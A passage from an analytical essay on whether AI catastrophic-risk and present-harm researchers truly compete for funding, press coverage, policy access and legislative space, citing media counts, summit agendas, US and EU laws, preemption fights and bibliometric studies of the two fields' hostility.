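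This fits the headline experiments. People seem able to take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but they can read only one article at a time. The comparison with AI is inexact because a pandemic and a warming climate are separate subjects, whereas one article about AI can cover both discrimination and extinction. A reader interested in one may also read about the other. But an editor who has already run an AI story that day may not want another.

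### What the press has printed

The best available count suggests that only a small minority of news stories about AI foreground the possibility of extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 online articles that mentioned some negative effect of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Each article could belong to several categories. Critics commonly assume that extinction dominates the news about AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports a complaint by the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt that some journalism foregrounds this possibility.

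| Type of harm or risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Nature editors' description of present harms as deprived of attention.

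These figures are approximate. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to classify the articles, and in a sample of 1,060 summaries it put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They also couldn't collect most articles behind paywalls. More importantly, they counted a front-page warning from Geoffrey Hinton the same as a short item about a chatbot, so extinction could have a modest share of the articles but a much larger share of the front pages.

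The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). In the United States, right-leaning outlets' coverage of AI safety centred on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about unreliable systems. Discrimination or toxic content also featured in 36% of the right-leaning outlets' articles, compared with 25% for left-leaning ones. If stories about extinction pushed out stories about discrimination, the right-leaning share should have been lower. Many present-harm researchers would find little comfort in this, because the discrimination that right-leaning outlets covered was often bias against conservatives, or Gemini's pictures of America's founding fathers as people of colour. The right-leaning articles were also only about 6% of the American sample.

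Coverage of AI's dangers has grown so much that a research community could lose a large part of its share and still get more articles. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for ones containing both an AI term and a risk term. These rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, an almost 25-fold increase, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022. If the Journal had published the same number of articles in both years, a topic's share of the AI-risk coverage would have had to fall by about 96% before it lost any articles. The Journal's total space may be limited, but the amount it gives to AI clearly isn't fixed, and most of the added space must have come from other subjects.

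Shen's search was broad enough to include articles that mention AI and an unrelated risk. Its results also offer little support for either community's view of what fills the news. Shen sorted the articles into seven standard categories of AI risk, and four produced usable measures of coverage: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The categories for discrimination and for the safety and failures of AI systems did not. A business newspaper may give both communities' concerns less coverage than fraud and data centres.

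Present AI harms and catastrophic AI risks may compete more with other AI news for press coverage than with each other. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks media reports of harm from AI, incidents have been getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides these reports into 14 themes and finds that some have a growing share of the coverage and others a shrinking one, though a theme with a shrinking share isn't necessarily getting fewer articles.

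Nobody seems to have published a count of how coverage from 2025 and 2026 divides between present harms and catastrophe. The balance may have changed, because extinction is now a mainstream story. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and says the company has no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. His remarks came weeks before the company's stock market listing, and many people took them as either a public relations blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear. The second reaction reflects an old suspicion that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Axios rejects it, pointing out that influential figures in AI have said similar things for years.

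### Which messages move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) note in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet this concern hasn't produced a mass movement. In October 2025 they tested which messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

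Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. Each theme had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist largely caused the low score for mental health, so the exact order is not very reliable. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

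The test can't show whether one message weakens another, such as whether people who hear about jobs become less concerned about extinction, or the reverse. Participants had to choose between messages, so even someone who found both alarming could vote for only one. The ranking is still useful to a campaigner who has room for only one message.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations and take the risk of extinction seriously, see the two kinds of message as complementary. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children because this could build public demand for laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through years of extinction warnings, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports linked chatbots to suicides.

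If catastrophic-risk campaigners take this advice, they will publicize present harms, though not necessarily the ones present-harm researchers most want to discuss. None of the six themes was specifically about biased decisions or surveillance, and the closest theme, inequality, was among the less persuasive.

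## Access to policymakers and space in laws

Some kinds of access to policymakers are much more firmly limited than grants or news coverage. A summit has a limited number of seats, a congressional hearing usually has three or four witnesses, and an official who spends an afternoon on bioweapons can't spend it on biased hiring software. Governments can hire more officials, but each minister's time is still limited.

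A law can cover discrimination in one chapter and catastrophe in another, and a single duty, such as reporting accidents to a regulator, can serve both aims. But a legislature has limited time to pass laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the US House of Representatives over the summer of 2026. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, so none had yet taken another's place there.

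### The guest list at Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park for governments, companies and invited experts. The guests included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which campaign on catastrophic risk. Some places also went to the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which are closer to present-harm research.

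Present harms got less of the agenda than catastrophic risks at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The government devoted the summit to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Three of the first day's four round tables on risk covered deliberate misuse, unexpected leaps in ability and loss of control. The fourth covered effects on society, including bias and inequality. More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other organisations signed an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity" that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

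Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, turned this complaint into a general argument. They point out that research on discrimination, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers was growing quickly, yet the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes. They call the result a "visibility gap". An official who learns about AI mainly from such meetings could hear a lot about loss of control without learning anything about the people who label training data for low pay. To help close the gap, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, grouped by whether they affect individuals, society or the natural world.

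Their review makes a good case that the harms are well documented, but it doesn't measure how much time the summits gave to each subject or test whether catastrophic risk displaced the others. The Bletchley round tables support their claim about emphasis, but present harms lost time on the agenda only if they would otherwise have had more. The British government called the summit because it was worried about frontier AI. Without that worry, there would probably have been no summit, rather than a summit on discrimination. The more plausible loss is the time of the civil servants who organised it, some of whom might otherwise have been working on rules for systems already in use.

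Neither community tends to stress that countries also have unequal influence over AI rules. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, warn that if rich countries write the rules, they may not recognise the harms that people in poorer countries suffer. They want the United Nations to give those countries a say. They cite Bletchley as a sign of a worldwide wish for common ethical standards, not as an example of distraction.

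### Staff and witnesses

A community can also gain influence by placing people inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was supporting more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship programme. Critics feared that it would turn policymakers' attention towards distant dangers.

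A fellow whose salary comes from outside the office adds to its staff, so no expert on discrimination has to lose a job. But the senator has no more time to read than before. If the only person in the office who understands AI came through a network of people worried about catastrophe, this could easily affect which memos reach the senator. To show that it does, researchers would have to compare the work of offices that had fellows with that of similar offices that didn't.

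Hearings are easier to examine because the witness lists are public. In May 2025, while Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, a House subcommittee heard four witnesses on AI regulation. Three came from the US Chamber of Commerce, the free-market think tank R Street and the investment company General Catalyst. The fourth was Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. No catastrophic-risk researcher testified, but it would be odd to attribute that to Kak's inclusion when the other three witnesses came from business and its allies.

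The two communities have also shared a panel. In September 2024 a Senate subcommittee invited four people with experience of AI companies, including Margaret Mitchell, one of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors who had disowned the pause letter, and William Saunders, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. The majority party chooses most of the witnesses at a hearing, so the number of seats for industry critics depends heavily on which party won the last election.

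Access to a president is even scarcer. On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives signed an accord with Donald Trump on the safety of advanced models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In both cases, politicians and executives, not present-harm researchers, had the power to refuse catastrophic-risk campaigners.

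### A report with a narrower scope

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, may be the best evidence for the visibility gap. It assesses the science for governments and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second, in February 2026, has none of these sections, although it covers AI's effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. The law firm Trowers says the new edition focuses more narrowly on emerging risks.

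The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines emerging risks as those that arise "at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities", and notes that some are already causing documented harm. The definition therefore covers present as well as future risks. It includes a chatbot that helps a criminal today, but not software that wrongly marks a defendant as dangerous, because that software isn't a general-purpose system. Much of what present-harm researchers study is excluded for the same reason.

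This is a real loss of space in an influential document. It's less clear that catastrophic-risk researchers took the space, since a narrower scope also makes a report easier to write and update. More than 100 experts contributed, and they didn't all come from one side. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) lists among Australia's contributors both Good Ancestors Policy, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, and Old Ways New, an Indigenous-led consultancy.

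Governments can also commission another report. In July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, with a subtitle referring to evidence on opportunities, risks and impacts. A second report can cover subjects the first leaves out, but officials still need time to read both.

### What the laws contain

If concern about catastrophe displaced present harms from legislation, the laws should show it. The table compares three.

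| Law | On present harms | On catastrophic risk | Useful for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Bans on practices such as social scoring; duties for AI used in hiring, credit and policing | Duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most powerful models | Reports of serious incidents |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | None | Little |
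| California's SB 53 (2025) | Almost nothing | Published plans for managing catastrophic risk | Plans for a public computing cluster |

The EU AI Act is the clearest case of lawmakers addressing one concern without dropping the other. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already included bans on some uses of AI and rules for high-risk uses. Lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models, largely in response to systems like ChatGPT. The final version kept the earlier rules and also requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system.

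The EU AI Act's incident-reporting duty can serve both communities. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines serious incidents to include deaths, major disruption to infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty could therefore cover both a model that discriminates and a model that helps shut down a power grid. LawAI warns that the scope of the duty is legally uncertain, which gives both communities a reason to argue for a broad reading.

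There has been less agreement since the law passed. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the Commission proposed postponing the rules that matter most to present-harm researchers, which cover high-risk uses such as banks' credit software. The Commission presented the delay as a way to simplify regulation and help European companies compete. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* attributes it to a wider attack on AI rules as bad for innovation, which it sees spreading from the United States to Europe. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence of displacement, especially since catastrophic-risk researchers gain nothing from the delay.

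The biggest companies had not welcomed the other chapter either. They had lobbied to keep their general-purpose AI out of the strictest rules, according to Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*.

California offers a rough test of whether the two communities' bills compete, because its governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on both kinds in successive years. In 2024 he signed laws on disclosing training data and labelling AI-generated content, but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. In 2025 he signed SB 53, its milder successor, and a law on companion chatbots, but vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. A governor might be willing to anger technology companies only so many times a year, so that one community's bill could crowd out the other's. These few decisions fit that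 explanation about as well as the simpler one, that Newsom judged each bill on its contents and the strength of the opposition.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one based on giving people notice, not with a law on catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both challenged the original law in court, but no court had ruled yet. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

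### The fight over state laws

The communities have cooperated most visibly in defending the right of American states to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The opponents formed an unusual coalition. Civil rights groups, unions and the AI Now Institute wanted to protect state laws on discrimination, privacy and children. Catastrophic-risk campaigners such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wanted to protect future laws on advanced AI. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected, and they probably influenced Republican senators more than any researcher did, so the two communities deserve only part of the credit for the moratorium's defeat. The moratorium threatened laws that each community wanted, and neither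 tried to save its own by sacrificing the other's.

In November 2025, congressional Republicans tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) describes. When that failed, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC opposed the defence bill measure, the executive order and the White House's request.

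The next proposal was more tempting to one side. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have to publish how they handle any "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. In return, states would be barred for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

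A deal like this can create a zero-sum situation where none existed. Developers can have a duty to plan for catastrophe and still have to tell California what data they train on. But Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would override California's law on training data and part of its law on labelling AI content. Catastrophic-risk campaigners could have accepted the new duties while others bore much of the loss.

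They rejected the bargain. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called preemption (federal law overriding state law) a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but argued that states already did far more on child safety and consumer protection. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates rejected the bargain too.

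This is good evidence that the two communities can recognise a common interest, though not that either was being generous. The draft would also have overridden laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, so catastrophic-risk campaigners had protections of their own to lose. A harder test would be an offer that left those laws alone and sacrificed only laws on bias. Leicht proposes a different kind of deal in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, urging "safetyists", who worry about catastrophe, to come to terms with "accelerationists", who want fast development, before both lose influence to groups that Leicht thinks understand AI poorly. If safetyists took that advice and traded away state protections, present-harm researchers would have an excellent reason to feel robbed, and zero-sum bias would not explain their reaction.

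So far the proposals have moved in the other direction. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, covers only developers of very large models. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, and protect minors. On 19 November, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a planned revision that would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls the year a run of setbacks for the industry, which had also failed to persuade Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law.

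### After the midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so from January they control the committees, and through them most witness lists and bill schedules. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups backed by the AI industry did badly and those backing safety rules did well, and Hashim now expects a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters endorsed such rules and that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

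Some of the alliances from the preemption fight continued into the campaign. In October, the AI safety group Guardrails Action joined progressive organisations in a letter that threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

Winning may strain these alliances, because it's easier to agree on stopping a moratorium than on what to pass first. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) describe several groups within the Democratic Party, and one party insider told them there was no plan, "just various tribes warring in the dark". Progressives want protection for workers and moratoriums on data centres. Another group has taken up the demands of the AI safety lobby, such as independent audits of advanced models and limits on chip exports.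 A more cautious group would begin with disclosure rules that most people accept.

Legislative priority mattered little when Congress passed hardly any AI laws, but it will matter much more in a Congress that intends to pass a major one. If these groups start to argue next year over what Congress should take up first, they will be competing for something scarce, and the argument won't by itself be a sign of bias. A single bill could cover disclosure, audits and worker protection, but each addition gives some legislators another reason to vote against it.

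### Whether companies gain from the feud

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, think the conflict mainly benefits companies that oppose regulation. Both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Toner had earlier sat on OpenAI's board. They argue that the two communities agree on the main point, that AI poses serious risks and needs regulation, but help to "clear the field for tech lobbyists" by attacking each other while the industry lobbies against rules of every kind.

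They also list six policies that both communities could support for their own reasons:

- more AI expertise in government
- better ways of measuring what AI systems can do
- independent audits
- public tracking of incidents
- disclosure by developers
- clear liability for damage

The list has aged well. Audits, incident reports and disclosure are the three subjects on which the FRONTIER Act would set national rules.

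Arnold and Toner offer decent evidence that opponents of regulation lump the two communities together. They cite a venture capitalist's manifesto that names "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" as parts of the same enemy. They offer much less evidence that the feud itself does damage. They observe that Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills and passed hardly any, but Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects, including bills whose supporters get along.

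There is somewhat better evidence that politicians and companies use one community's arguments to resist the other. Nick Clegg of Meta used the distraction argument, as the previous section described. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month after Arnold and Toner's article, he objected that it applied regardless of "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" or makes critical decisions. Present-harm researchers had been saying for years that regulation should concentrate on how people use AI. Newsom used a version of their argument against a bill on catastrophic risk, although he may simply have agreed with them. Technology companies had also lobbied hard against the bill, and he might well have vetoed it even if the two communities had been on good terms.

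Later events give mixed support to Arnold and Toner's argument. The industry lost the moratorium vote when both communities opposed it, but governors, attorneys general and children's advocates opposed it too, so it's unclear how much the researchers' unity mattered. In Colorado, opponents used lawsuits and federal pressure to weaken a discrimination law with no visible help from catastrophic-risk researchers, so companies can evidently win without the feud.

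Industry money may affect access to policymakers more than the conflict between researchers does. Goldstein (2026), in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, reports that members of the Democrats' AI commission had received outsized support from campaign groups funded by the industry. Even united researchers would have had to compete with those groups for the commission's attention.

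To confirm Arnold and Toner's claim, someone would need to find legislators who dropped or weakened a bill because its natural supporters were fighting one another. Interviews with congressional staff could settle this fairly inexpensively. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that the feud gives opponents of regulation some useful quotations, but there is little basis for saying that it has kept a law that either community wanted from passing.

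## How common the attacks are, and what else could explain them

In a 2022 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". The public statements of 2022 and 2023 give the same impression, but they can't show how widespread the hostility is, because researchers who have no quarrel with the other community rarely say so publicly.

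### Attacks in research papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety by how each treats the other field. About half are ethics papers published since 2018 at FAccT and a similar conference, AIES. The other half are safety papers. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the researchers extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

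A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, or with the tension between the fields. The integration score measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns and methods together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so the combinations of high and low scores give four types of paper. The figures below leave out 19 papers with no full text online, and some counts are calculated from published percentages.

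| How the paper treats the other field | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Sets both fields' concerns side by side | Low | High | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Joins the two fields' concerns | High | High | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |
| Attacks its framing | High | Low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |

95.4% of the papers did not engage substantively with the other field, and only 32 attacked it. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, which fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to step back came mostly from AI ethicists.

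Even the figure of 32 may overstate the hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this type "radical confrontation", but a courteous argument that the other field is mistaken would also score high on engagement and low on integration. One of their examples is the argument that people who worry about losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack. A researcher can make that objection without feeling that the other field has taken anything from them.

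The model may also have missed some attacks. To check its scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: 172 that the model had at first put in one of the three rare types, and 100 picked at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons seemed good. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but because they had seen the model's reasons, the higher figures are weak evidence that a fresh reader would agree with the model.

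A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out rare mistakes. Even if the sample contained no missed attacks, the model could have missed attacks in up to 3% of the roughly 3,400 papers it set aside, or about 100 papers. That would be three times as many attacks as the model found, though still a small part of the literature.

The subjects of the confrontational papers don't suggest a fight over budgets. About 38% of them deal with reward modelling, in which developers train AI systems on human preferences, compared with 10% of the papers that leave the other field alone. In some of the confrontational papers, researchers question whether anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single target. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a second model to label the stance of each of the 163 papers in the rare types on particular risks and remedies. Only about 17 of the 1,254 stances were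 outright rejections of the risk or the remedy, though nobody checked the labels against human judgment.

Reviewers and editors keep research papers fairly polite, and much of the fighting happened elsewhere, including on social media, which can be far nastier. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a doctoral thesis on evaluating AI, Johnson recalls the "AI Twitter wars" of 2023, in which factions formed around extinction or present harm and left little room for dialogue. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used a language model to label Reddit posts about AI. The model classed 30.0% of posts as toxic in communities that supported AI, opposed it or brought the two sides together, and 4.4% in general AI communities. Those figures concern enthusiasts and opponents of AI, so they can't be applied to the two groups of researchers. Nobody seems to have made a similar count of researchers' posts and press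 statements.

### Working apart and fighting

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the divide as a "schism". They mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field.

Their own figures make the schism look less complete. They labeled a paper pure safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise, then classified authors the same way. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27.0% were pure safety, 22.0% pure ethics and 51.0% mixed. The safety keywords include "autonomous systems", a phrase many engineers use without thinking about catastrophe, so some of the "safety" authors may not belong to the catastrophic-risk community.

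The 83.1% doesn't seem to take these mixed authors into account. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' are with other ethics researchers. For every 100 links between the fields, that implies 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Links within a field would then be 491 out of 591, which is 83.1% with no mixed category. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either left out mixed authors' links or assigned each mixed author to one side. If researchers ignored field when choosing co-authors, roughly half of these links would stay within one field, so the preference for one's own side is real. But "four out of five collaborations" describes the network poorly, because half the regular authors have used both vocabularies.

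Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 researchers, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. However, the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and left the network unchanged. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect everybody, whatever their subject. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, which is better evidence of separation.

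None of this evidence measures hostility. Dermatologists and heart surgeons also seldom write papers together, and people don't take that as a sign of conflict. Most researchers seem to ignore the other field in their papers, so the question is why a few people attack it, and why more of them come from the ethics side.

### Real scarcity

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide as a struggle over "scarce resources", including attention, public awareness and funding. They assume these resources are scarce without testing whether they are. They also left funding out of their analysis, though they say it may be a main cause of the attacks.

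An observer who judged the competition accurately would complain mostly about resources that both communities draw on, such as summit agendas and academic posts, and would say little about philanthropic grants, which mostly come from different donors. An observer with a zero-sum bias would complain about the grants as well. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that work on existential risk diverts funding as well as attention from present harms, which is some support for zero-sum bias. But few researchers have studied the other side's donors, and someone can be wrong about where a grant would have gone without generally assuming that one side's gain is the other's loss.

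*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes how scarce funding affects science in general. Applicants cut corners, reviewers assess proposals from close colleagues and friends, and some researchers fear that a reviewer will steal their ideas. These are offences against close competitors, whereas the public attacks on AI researchers have mostly been between people who apply to different funders.

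*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference for both fields. Respondents rated how much a lack of money had held back their research with human participants, on a scale from 0 to 4. Technical researchers averaged 2.1 and sociotechnical researchers, who study AI in its social setting, averaged 2.2. These categories only roughly match the two communities, and such studies are unusually expensive (one interviewee had needed $300,000), so researchers in both groups may feel short of money when planning one. Still, the averages don't suggest that one side feels much shorter of money than the other. Some researchers do notice an imbalance. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence".

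If real scarcity or zero-sum bias drives the attacks, they should follow the other side's gains. Consistent with this, Bristow and colleagues note that the tension had existed for years but became more noticeable with the press coverage and open letters of 2023. Yet one of the harshest attacks followed a disaster for the other side. Gebru's Wired article appeared on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Researchers worried about losing money to the movement should have been less worried that month than at any time in the previous year. But the bankruptcy was also strong evidence for researchers who distrusted the movement, and it gave editors a topical reason to print their criticism.

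Two episodes don't establish a trend, and nobody seems to have tracked hostility from year to year. The 32 confrontational papers average about four a year, too few to compare their timing with the dates of large grants.

### Disagreement about the facts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) illustrates how far apart experts are. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. If LeCun is right, a conference on loss of control is a waste of time even if it takes no money from anyone else.

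If the attacks come from factual disagreement rather than scarcity, critics would object even to work that takes nothing from them, and they would stop if they came to believe in the danger, even if budgets stayed the same. Critics clearly do make objections that don't depend on scarcity. Mittelstadt and Wachter's complaint about science fiction, for example, would make sense even if news coverage were unlimited. Many AI researchers share the opinion behind it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 55% of the 671 people who answered the question thought that concerns about future risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

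Some catastrophic-risk researchers think the disagreement comes from an assumption about progress. They say present-harm researchers judge AI by what it can do now, while they themselves consider what it will do after several more years of improvement. If so, two people could agree about every existing system and still find each other's priorities absurd.

Johnson thinks the difference goes deeper, to what counts as knowledge about an AI system. While taking part in the debates of 2023, Johnson kept hearing people ask why someone like the "Godfather of AI" saw sparks of pre-consciousness in language models when others did not. Johnson answers that much safety research treats a model as a device whose inputs and outputs can be scored, while ethics researchers more often ask how people and institutions give those outputs their meaning, and whose values are taken for granted in a test. Researchers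 may therefore disagree about whether a test result is a finding about the model or about the test.

The survey by Bo and colleagues found a modest difference of this kind. For a serious present-day risk, their statistical model estimates that sociotechnical researchers rate methods involving human participants 0.74 points more useful than other methods. Adding up the model's published effects gives a gap of 0.42 points for technical researchers. For a serious future risk, such as human extinction, the gap is 0.41 points for sociotechnical researchers and 0.09 for technical ones. Researchers who value different kinds of evidence will often be unimpressed by each other's papers, but that alone seems unlikely to produce a feud.

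The same survey is some evidence that factual disagreement doesn't fully explain the conflict. Respondents from different disciplines largely agreed about the seriousness of four risks, including human extinction, yet interviewees still described tension between the communities. One interviewee asked whether people could approach their differences in a structured way instead of reacting with "I hate this" or "I love this". But people who attend a conference for both fields probably agree more than most, and the survey can't show what the harshest critics believe.

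Scientists also often disagree about facts without accusing one another of bad faith. Such disagreement explains why someone would write a rebuttal, but much of the language of 2023 went beyond rebuttal.

### Disagreement about values

People who agree on the facts can still rank dangers differently. Bristow and colleagues describe the values behind catastrophic-risk research as mainly utilitarian, with the goal of protecting as many people as possible, including future generations. Present-harm research prioritizes the people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Roytburg and Miller describe what present-harm researchers fear as "deferred justice", in which equality has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger.

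If different values cause the conflict, it should continue even when researchers agree on the odds of catastrophe. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%. One may think this risk outweighs every other problem because so many lives are at stake. The other may think nobody has the right to tell a person imprisoned because of a faulty algorithm that their case is less urgent.

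This explanation works only while the danger is distant or improbable. If both researchers thought AI was likely to kill everyone within ten years, they would expect the person in prison to die too, and a commitment to the worst off would be a reason to work on preventing it. As researchers have come to predict dangerous AI sooner, the disagreement has come to depend more on whether those predictions are right, so values probably explain less of the conflict than they did in 2016.

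About 31% of the confrontational research papers deal with moral reasoning, as do 31% of the papers that combine the two fields' concerns. That is three times the share among papers that don't engage with the other field. Questions about values seem to bring the fields into contact without determining whether the contact is friendly.

### Distrust of the funders and their ideas

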